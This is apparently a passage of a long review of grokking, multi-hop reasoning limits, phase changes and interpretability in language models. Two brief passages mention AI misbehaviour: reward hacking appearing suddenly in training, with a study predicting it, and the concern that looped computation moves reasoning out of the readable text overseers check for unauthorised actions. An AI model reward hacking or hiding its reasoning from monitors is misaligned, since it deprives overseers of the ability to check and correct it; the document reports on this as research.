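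A model can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that somebody was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that the model has to find through such a link. Guessing scores 33.3%. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, the eight-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The researchers also tried other designs, including several that mixed attention with other mechanisms, but none was reliable.

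This result alone is not enough to conclude that the small networks' failure persists at scale, because eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens are modest by current standards and the strongest commercial models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, an online report from January 2026, tested those models on chains of real facts without letting them write out their reasoning. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The chains were unusual enough that a model was unlikely to have seen the answers, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

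| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include help from filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but no more layers for a fact to pass through before the answer. The Gemini figures are also less certain than the others because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. The tester had to prompt it to answer directly, and there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning anyway.

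In the same report, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed and repeated them along with the question. Large commercial models can evidently do something close to the task that the eight-billion-parameter models failed. The two groups of models differ in size, data and training methods, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to any one of these.

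The toy experiments did correctly predict which questions would be harder for large models. Wang's network could use two facts side by side more easily than one after the other, and large models show the same contrast. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two known numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which somebody died. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89% to 36%. Naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, but here the model has to do it in the layers that remain after it finds the sum.

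The evidence that familiarity with a fact matters is weaker. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. And the toy explanation concerns whether a fact has appeared as the second hop of a chain, which is different from whether it is well known.

### Four or five hops, and a possible loop

By September 2026 the limit had moved again. Rohan Subramani gave 24 questions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and told both models to answer without reasoning. OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 answers from each model. The questions in one set had the same ending, but each started further back than the last. In all of them, the model had to get from a capital city to the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element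 with that atomic number.

| How the question identified the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal, with hand-picked questions, so the exact limits are unreliable. But the difference between the models is too large to be noise, and Astra is unlikely to have trained on the questions, because Subramani made up many of them.

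The work on small networks offers a possible explanation. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Astra uses looping, also called recurrent depth, and OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited how far the model relies on it. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Wang's and Zhang's teams had found the same remedy in small networks.

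Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that looping is the cause. Subramani reports that the company attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence, but finds this unsatisfying because greater intelligence must still have some mechanism. Gemini 3 Pro had already improved a great deal on GPT-4, and there are no comparable reports about its design, so looping may be only one of several ways to lengthen the chain. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they loop.

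### Multiplication beyond the training range

Multiplying long numbers also takes many dependent steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication in one of the few direct attempts to make a large language model grok. They trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million problems of up to three digits by three digits, or four digits by two digits. The model became almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes but failed on larger ones.

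The team then kept training well past the point where accuracy on familiar problem sizes had stopped rising. One run used only questions and answers, and lasted 420,000 training steps (60 passes through the data) at a cost of $50,000. The other used examples with every step of the calculation written out, and lasted 30,000 training steps (40 passes) at a cost of $40,000. Neither run improved performance on larger problems.

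This is good evidence that training longer was not a practical solution, but it isn't a test of grokking in the original sense, because the model already succeeded on held-out problems of the same kind. Sixty passes are also few by the standards of toy models. Wang's network needed over 1,000 before it could chain familiar facts. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the task was too hard for the model to form a well-organised internal representation. They added that even if grokking eventually happened, it would be a very inefficient way to teach multiplication.

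They also found that the model relied on shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both right without carrying out the multiplication. The middle digits are much harder. To get the thousands digit of 1,234 × 5,678, one adds four products of single digits, 8 + 14 + 18 + 20 = 60, and the 6 carried from the hundreds column, which itself depends on six other products. The total is 66, so the thousands digit is 6.

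Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit by four-digit multiplication to examine how these middle digits go wrong. The network got less than 1% of the answers right. It learned the digits at the two ends quickly, but its loss on four middle digits stopped falling. The network was not fitting its training examples, so this failure is different from memorising without generalising.

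The same network reached 100% accuracy with a different training schedule. At first each example included all the written steps, and the researchers removed a few more in every epoch until the network had to go straight from question to answer. Inside the successful network, the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions in the sequence, and the second layer retrieves the relevant ones. The network also represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, which are among the periods that language models use for addition. The failed network had no such pattern.

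So two layers are enough for the task, but ordinary training doesn't find the solution. Much the same was true of the small networks that failed on modular polynomials. Bai's team also got the network to learn the task without seeing any written steps, by adding a term to the loss that rewards it for keeping track of the running total in each column.

They conclude that scale does not help, because a network with 12 layers also stayed below 1%. But they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95% after further training, so their conclusion holds only for the small sizes they tried themselves.

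*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distant connections result from writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step needs only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair point about the task, but a person chose the grid. A general language model receives its numbers as a line of tokens and has to find a suitable arrangement itself.

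### Half-learned skills that interfere

Small networks also learn ordinary addition in an unexpected order. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a network with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers below 1,000. A person starts with the units and carries leftwards, but the network learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when it had to write the units first.

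Zhao's team attribute this to correlations in the data. If one of the four numbers begins with a 9, the total is probably large, so a single input digit helps predict the answer's thousands digit. But whatever the last digit of any one number is, the answer's units digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Lower digits become predictable only once the network has partly learned the carries. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the network failed to learn the lower digits too. It also failed when the answers were correct but errors in the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss, so noise in the answers was not the cause.

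In sorting, the network learned several skills at the same time, and these sometimes interfered with one another. Given 6,589 and 6,682, for example, it might return 6,582 and 6,689, with the last digits swapped. Such mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of lists where two digits implied opposite orders, as the hundreds and last digits do here, and in 3.6% of lists where they implied the same order. The ordinary test error was 1.7%.

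The reversed order of learning persisted in a model with 100 million parameters, and also appeared when the team trained the pretrained Pythia-1B on the same sums. Two formats with written working changed how learning progressed, but neither produced the order a person would follow. This part of the toy result therefore carries over, at least to a model of a billion parameters. However, an odd order of learning isn't a failure if the model ends up adding correctly.

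To look for this failure, Zhao and colleagues lengthened 50 school mathematics problems that involve adding several amounts. In one, a man sells DVDs, and each extra clause adds another group of customers. All ten open language models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew from one to six. The models often left out an amount or counted one twice, which the researchers liken to the mixing errors in sorting.

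The resemblance is loose, and they accept that it does not prove a shared mechanism. Longer sums are harder for almost any method. A model that handled each amount correctly 99% of the time would get 96% of four-amount problems right and 90% of ten-amount problems, even if its skills did not compete. The toy explanation would have more support if, among problems of the same length, errors rose specifically where two skills conflict, as they did in sorting.

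### One pass and the whole system

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many dependent steps in one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token goes back in at the first layer. In the two-hop example, once the model has written "Michelle", the lower layers can look up her birth year as an ordinary single fact, and the upper layers don't need a second copy of that fact. Writing out the reasoning therefore serves much the same purpose as Zhang's loop, and the model can repeat it as often as needed.

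Early attempts to have models reason in writing gave poor results. Written steps did not help GPT-3 with larger multiplications. Wang's team also set a harder task, in which a model had to connect facts from among thousands to compare two entities. With the relevant facts in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored 33.3% when it answered directly and 31.3% when it reasoned in writing, while guessing would have scored 33.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 37.3% to 12.0% with written reasoning, mostly because it responded that the question had no answer. A small transformer that had grokked the same facts scored 99.3%. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to store knowledge in the weights, where training can combine it in advance.

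Those models are more than two years old, and written reasoning has improved greatly since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. Yet when Subramani made the same model answer immediately, it got the five-part question about Einstein's birthplace right only a fifth of the time, and it never decoded a short cipher from a worked example. Models still have difficulty with long chains in a single pass. Predictions that this would limit what language models could achieve were wrong, because the models can write out their reasoning first.

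Bigger and better-trained models can also combine more facts in a single pass. GPT-4 could answer hardly any two-hop questions this way, while Astra can manage four or five hops. The claim that transformers cannot combine facts internally was therefore too strong. The narrower finding, that a model has difficulty using a fact as a second step if it never used it that way in training, is better supported. Results on invented facts in Llama 3 and GPT-4o agree with it, though Zhang's looped networks show that it depends on the network's design.

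Wang and colleagues point out that the single-pass limit matters during pretraining because a model has no written reasoning steps to rely on then, and it has to work out whatever it failed to combine each time it is later asked. The limit also matters for oversight, because companies read models' written reasoning to check for unauthorised actions, and a model that can take only two or three steps in a single pass has to write down most of a complicated plan. Fortune reports that looping worries safety researchers because it moves some of the reasoning out of the text that people can read.

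## Are sudden jumps in large models the same phenomenon?

Language models gain some abilities within a short stretch of training, and their performance curves then look much like the late jump in the algebra networks. Researchers call these rapid changes phase changes. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum argued that both kinds of jump have a common cause. In their view, phase changes happen throughout the training of networks of all sizes, and grokking is what a phase change looks like when data are limited and regularisation is strong.

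### Circuits that need all their parts

Nanda and Lieberum trained small transformers on modular addition, five-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence and finding the largest number in a list. With plenty of data, none of the tasks showed grokking, because training loss and test loss fell together, though both fell suddenly after a slow start. When the researchers cut the data and added weight decay, the networks grokked all four tasks. For five-digit addition they used 700 examples out of billions of possible sums, so the network was doing more than filling small gaps in a table of known sums.

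They suggest the sudden drop occurs because a circuit often has several parts that help only in combination. Suppose the benefit of a two-part circuit is the product of its parts' strengths. When both strengths are 0.01, strengthening either part brings almost no benefit. When both are 0.5, the same increase brings fifty times as much. Each part's growth therefore speeds up the other's. Memorisation doesn't need this coordination, so it comes first when the training set is small, and weight decay later shifts the network towards the general circuit.

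A large model would contain many circuits that form at different times, and its smooth loss curve would be the sum of many small drops. This pattern appeared on a small scale in five-digit addition, where the loss dropped separately for each of the six digits of the answer.

Nanda described the extension to large models as speculative, and thought that grokking itself was probably not relevant to them, because they are rarely trained on the same text twice. The phase change might carry over, however, and if it did, dangerous abilities could also appear with little warning.

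### Induction heads

The best-studied phase change in language models is the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads, units within the model's attention layers, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a passage has already mentioned the Dursleys, for example, an induction head helps the model complete the name from its first token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each position information about the token before it, so the circuit requires both heads.

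In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in the same period the models became much better at using long contexts. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th. The change caused a visible bump in the training loss.

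It also made some predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a Harry Potter passage, the model wrongly expected another "Mrs Dursley".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team changed the attention layers so that each head could use the previous token directly. One-layer models then learned to use long contexts, which they otherwise barely did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced this ability. For the largest models, the evidence is mainly correlational, because the team had only about 15 checkpoints of each and did no removal experiments on them.

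Later work supports the idea that interacting parts produce the jump. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held chosen parts of a network's activity fixed while it trained on artificial data, and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the phase change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, notes that many individual heads in that study developed gradually and that the sharp change came from their combined effect.

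### A sudden grasp of grammar

BERT, a masked language model, learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Scores on the BLiMP grammar test jumped shortly afterwards.

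The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised this kind of attention. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The penalty prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, which suggests that the attention pattern helps to cause that improvement. But the model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned some grammar in another way. Rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar and made the model worse overall. The small benefit of a brief penalty faded with longer training.

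As in the algebra networks, an internal change came before the change in test scores. Chen and colleagues describe a "memorization phase" between these two changes, but they mean that the model's internal activity became more complex. They do not report a period in which BERT did well on its training sentences but failed on new ones.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of many small jumps into a mathematical model. It treats knowledge as a list of separate skills, or quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. Networks learn the most often used skills first. If the share of predictions that use the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), and each skill lowers the loss equally wherever it applies, then the avoidable loss left after n skills is roughly proportional to

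n^−α

With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the remaining avoidable loss. The average loss therefore falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill in one jump.

Michaud's team built an artificial dataset with this structure, made up of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros included an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss declined smoothly.

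The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss fell at one size, but for most it fell at several. They suggest that this is because most predictions draw on many skills. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since enough small jumps can add up to any smooth curve.

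Other models of scaling explain the same smooth curves without such sharp jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from the data, but in its model, networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantisation model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. This weakens the comparison with grokking, which happens over training steps.

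Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the jumps directly with a method called POLCA. It splits each change in a token's loss into contributions from different directions of movement in the weights, then groups tokens whose contributions change in similar ways. In a nine-million-parameter model learning three-digit addition, grouping by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that involve carrying. With POLCA, one group was 97% carries. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden changes for particular grammatical constructions.

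A sudden change in one direction's contribution does not necessarily mean a sudden gain in ability, because other directions can cancel it out. In the Wikipedia model, movement in one direction improved predictions for one group of tokens and worsened them for a similar group. The method also takes a lot of compute, and the team has used it only on small models.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

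Many claims about sudden jumps concern emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of them. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰:

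| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% removes two errors from a typical answer but leaves the score near zero, while raising it from 90% to 99% removes less than one error but increases the score by 55 percentage points.

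Schaeffer's team found that, in the GPT-3 family, accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or nothing.

The objection is strong where a claim rests on accuracy alone, but it does not explain every jump. Chen's team found sudden changes in BERT with continuous scores, and the bump that Olsson's team found is in the loss itself. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions and found that performance began to rise once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the score was the probability of the right answer. *Evidence of Phase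 Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

The evidence also depends on whether researchers compare finished models or follow one model through training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), task performance that seemed to jump between finished models of different sizes improved smoothly during training. A jump between sizes is therefore poor evidence of a phase change within a single training run, which is where grokking occurs.

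### Jumps without memorisation

Even a real phase change is not necessarily grokking. When induction heads form, a language model is usually still on its first pass through the text and has not fitted its training data. In one version of Michaud's experiment, every batch contained freshly generated examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. They still learned each subtask suddenly.

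Grokking can also occur without a complex circuit. The linear models described earlier generalised late, although they had no hidden parts that could strengthen one another. Nanda and Lieberum's account may be right about modular addition, but delayed generalisation and phase changes each occur without the other.

Induction heads also show that researchers can study a phase change in language models directly, without algebra tables. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of passages per update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per passage). The number of updates before induction heads began to form was about

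574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages per update, it gives about 780 updates, or over 400 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

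### Progress measures on other tasks

Nanda and colleagues presented progress measures partly as a way to understand emergence in general, but theirs required knowing the algorithm the network ends up with. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes three measures without this requirement, which Satvik Golechha proposed in 2024. The first is activation sparsity, which Golechha found could level off before grokking. The second is the entropy of the weights' absolute sizes, which measures how spread out they are and is supposed to fall sharply when the network generalises. The third is how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero, on the idea that a general solution should be more stable.

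Measures such as weight entropy are easy to calculate on any network, but a change in them is harder to interpret. An engineer who sees weight entropy fall in a language model cannot tell from this which ability is about to appear. The measures in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) similarly show hidden progress on several algebraic tasks without any analysis of the task, but they reveal less about the algorithm.

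Measures that gave early warning of generalisation on one toy task may also fail to do so on another. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted existing measures to a network trained to classify whether two numbers were both odd or both even. Restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, although generalisation was delayed by thousands of epochs. Another measure changed only when test loss did.

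Lin and Wang found an earlier sign by briefly raising or lowering weight decay at different points in training. In one run, early changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. From about epoch 5,000, while test accuracy was still at chance, raising weight decay reliably made the network generalise sooner and lowering it made it generalise later. This sign can't be used as a warning, because the researchers could find it only after continuing 3,310 altered copies of that run to see when each one generalised.

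### Speeding up grokking

If slow generalisation depends on a weak but steady signal in training, strengthening that signal should make generalisation happen sooner. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this by modifying the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss. The method adds a multiple of the running average of recent gradients to the current one. Averaging largely cancels rapid fluctuations but preserves slow trends.

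On multiplication modulo 97, a network needed 39,890 steps to reach 95% validation accuracy with ordinary training. A version of Grokfast reduced this to 2,940 steps, and adding weight decay brought it down to about 790, roughly fifty times faster than ordinary training. Using the slow part of the gradient alone did not work. On handwritten digits, Grokfast shortened the delay by a factor of 22 and raised final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%.

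These results don't show that Grokfast helps ordinary training. The tests on digits, molecules and film reviews used the altered training conditions from *Omnigrok*, which produce a delay that ordinary training on those tasks doesn't have. Common optimisers also use a running average of gradients, called momentum, so a fair test would compare Grokfast with a well-tuned optimiser on a language model's normal pretraining. The fiftyfold figure is little help in predicting the result.

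### Jumps in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, companies often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Performance can rise suddenly at this stage because a model that succeeds more often produces more useful examples for itself. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 1,000 attempts per training step. About 90% of steps contain no success to learn from. If its success rate reaches 1%, a typical step contains ten successes, so progress speeds up. This doesn't happen in training on a fixed table, where the network doesn't produce its own examples.

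A long period of near-zero reward followed by a rapid rise is not enough to show grokking. The model was failing on its training problems during that period, whereas a grokking network has already learned to solve them before it generalises. An all-or-nothing reward can also make steady improvement look sudden, as in Schaeffer's example.

Unwanted behaviour can also appear suddenly. Olsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened with reward hacking, where a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a 2026 study that Barez and colleagues describe, Abahana and others predicted reward hacking between successive checkpoints of language models trained on human feedback. Given one case that led to hacking and one that did not, their method would rank the first as riskier 82% of the time. It used signs such as how far the model's behaviour had drifted and how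 varied its outputs were, none of which comes from the circuits of algebra networks.

### Has anyone forecast a jump?

No one is known to have used a measure derived from toy models to forecast a jump in a large language model. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, as it was for Nanda's progress measures. Such evidence can show that a warning sign existed, but not whether anyone would have recognised it or how often it would have raised a false alarm.

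Forecasts made in advance mostly use results from other language models. Aoyama's formula needs only the batch and context sizes, so engineers could apply it before a run begins, but it covers one circuit that researchers already knew to look for. Barez and colleagues also describe work by Snell and others, who trained small models further on a chosen task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of extra training data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This method also requires researchers to choose the ability in advance.

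## When may one reason from a small network to a large one?

In 2024, 389 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences mentioned grokking, double descent or the lottery ticket hypothesis (the idea that a large untrained network contains a small one that could learn the task equally well on its own). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes all three as edge cases, meaning that they surprise researchers but hardly appear in practical systems.

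They point out that grokking weakens as datasets grow, that it requires enlarged starting weights on images and text, and that Dziri's team failed to produce it in GPT-3. Pope had made largely the same argument in 2023, and the pretraining studies offer little evidence against it.

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that if grokking caused trouble in practice, even a narrow explanation could help engineers get rid of it. Since it doesn't, they think an explanation that covers only grokking may be no more useful than the solution to a puzzle. They still think grokking is useful as an extreme case for testing broad theories of how networks learn. Double descent has already served this purpose, because it challenged the textbook view that once a model has begun to overfit, making it larger only does harm.

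### Counting prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar made up a narrow explanation of grokking to show how easily one can fit the facts. They repeated a grokking experiment on OpenAI's task, rounded the network's parameters to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count, averaged over ten seeds, closely followed test accuracy. As a mock theory, they suggested that hidden symmetries in arithmetic make training favour prime weights.

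The number of primes rises because the weights grow. Most weights start as random numbers between plus and minus one divided by the square root of the number of parameters in the layer. In a layer with 10,000 parameters, that range is −0.01 to 0.01, so these weights all round to 0. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a weight counts only once it passes 1.5 and rounds to 2. The growth happens late in training, at about the time test accuracy rises.

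Some serious explanations of grokking also began with a quantity that changes when test accuracy does. One such explanation was falling rank, but when Mehendale and Chopra forced the rank down, generalisation came no earlier.

Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even weight size, the true cause of the pattern, may not be a useful explanation. *Omnigrok* is also a theory about weight size, but it is more useful than the prime count because Liu's team used it to produce delays on other kinds of data. Someone who took the prime count seriously might waste time trying to control the number of prime weights.

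An explanation can also be useless because it is too detailed. Anyone with a network's weights and training data can calculate every internal value and every change that training will make. These calculations predict the network's behaviour perfectly but give no principle that applies to other networks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. One is that curiosity is reason enough to study something. They reply that most researchers in this field want their work to be useful eventually, and cite a survey in which over half of machine learning papers named real-world application as a value. Another is that researchers already know all this. They reply that many papers still explain one phenomenon in isolation, though they admit this is a subjective judgement.

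The remaining objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanation will be useful. They answer that a rough estimate is better than a random one, and that funding bodies already rely on such estimates. This is true, but one of their own examples shows how rough the estimates can be. Prieto's team asked why networks without weight decay often fail to grok, which is among the narrowest questions in this field. Few people would have predicted that the answer lay in softmax, a function that most language models use.

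### What small networks are good for

Researchers can control a small network's training data completely. Wang's team chose which 2,000 facts a network would never see in a chain, so they knew exactly what it was failing to do. Muckatira's team used web text and could not control which phrases their models saw.

Small networks are also cheap enough to train many times. Ootani could compare 300 random seeds, while Dziri's team paid $90,000 for two long runs of GPT-3. Repeated runs make it easier to show that an idea is wrong, as happened with falling rank.

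Jeffares and van der Schaar list low cost as an attraction of this research. They add that newcomers need little inside knowledge, that simple settings suit mathematical proof, and that researchers feel less pressure to beat a benchmark, so a negative result is still worth reporting.

Researchers also hope to understand small networks completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) progress towards this. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it seriously tried to understand has 432, and that attempt failed.

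Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must let someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the correct answers. Someone who knew only that the list has ten numbers might estimate 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by testing the network on random lists with the same amount of computation.

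The 432-parameter network chooses among ten positions and is right 95.3% of the time. Testing it on 10,000 random lists would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, so an explanation should give an equally close estimate with no more computation. The group worked out what several of the units compute, including some that keep track of the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the accuracy closely enough. Hilton writes that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

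The choice of task can be an obstacle, as well as the number of parameters. Wu's team proved accuracy guarantees for much larger networks, but those networks performed modular addition, whose structure mathematicians had already described in detail. The success may therefore owe a lot to the choice of task.

### Working on large models directly

Neel Nanda, whose team decoded the modular addition network, has since moved away from this kind of work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind reports that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures its progress on test tasks, and Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a focus on the problems of today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda's most ambitious early vision of the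 field is "probably dead". Chris Potts of Stanford University similarly argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that researchers should analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to show how their methods work.

Hilton instead concludes from the same difficulty that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. Networks with a few hundred parameters should probably be easy to understand fully before anyone can do the same for a model with billions.

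Both sides can be right, because they want different kinds of explanation. ARC's failure with a 432-parameter network is strong evidence that we are far from a complete explanation of a language model. But an incomplete explanation can still be correct and useful. Feucht's team, for example, found the units that do most of the adding in one layer of Llama, though they left nearly everything else in the model unexplained.

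### Possible causes and actual causes

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happened. Toy models are well suited to the first. Varma's simulation with two lookup tables showed one way grokking could happen, and the team then had to train real networks to see whether it does happen that way.

A toy model can also refute a general claim by providing a single counterexample. The linear models showed that late generalisation does not always mean a network has discovered an algorithm, and results from larger networks cannot change that. Showing that a large network behaves like a small one takes more evidence, because the two may differ in whatever causes the behaviour.

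Jeffares and van der Schaar take their standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to rescuing a theory from an awkward observation by adding an assumption with no testable consequences of its own. The suggestion that large models grok too quickly for anyone to notice risks becoming such an assumption. To make it testable, its proponents would have to predict how short the delay should be, or which changes in training should make it long enough to measure.

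Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Most studies of circuits aim to learn about a whole population from a few members rather than to describe a single case, but researchers seldom say which population they mean. A network trained on modular addition may have the same basic design as a language model, but its training data is very different, so it is unclear why it should count as a typical member of any population that includes both.

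### When two models have the same circuit

Trott proposes five ways parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, form at a similar stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect similarly to other parts, or have a similar geometry in the weights or internal activity. A finding may carry over in some of these respects but not others.

To test this, Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the token just before the current one in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each size. At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

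Strong heads of this kind consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in the score of each model's strongest head. In larger models these heads appeared slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and reached higher levels. Their positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Finding such a head in one model is therefore a reason to expect one in another model by the same stage of training, but not to expect it in the same place.

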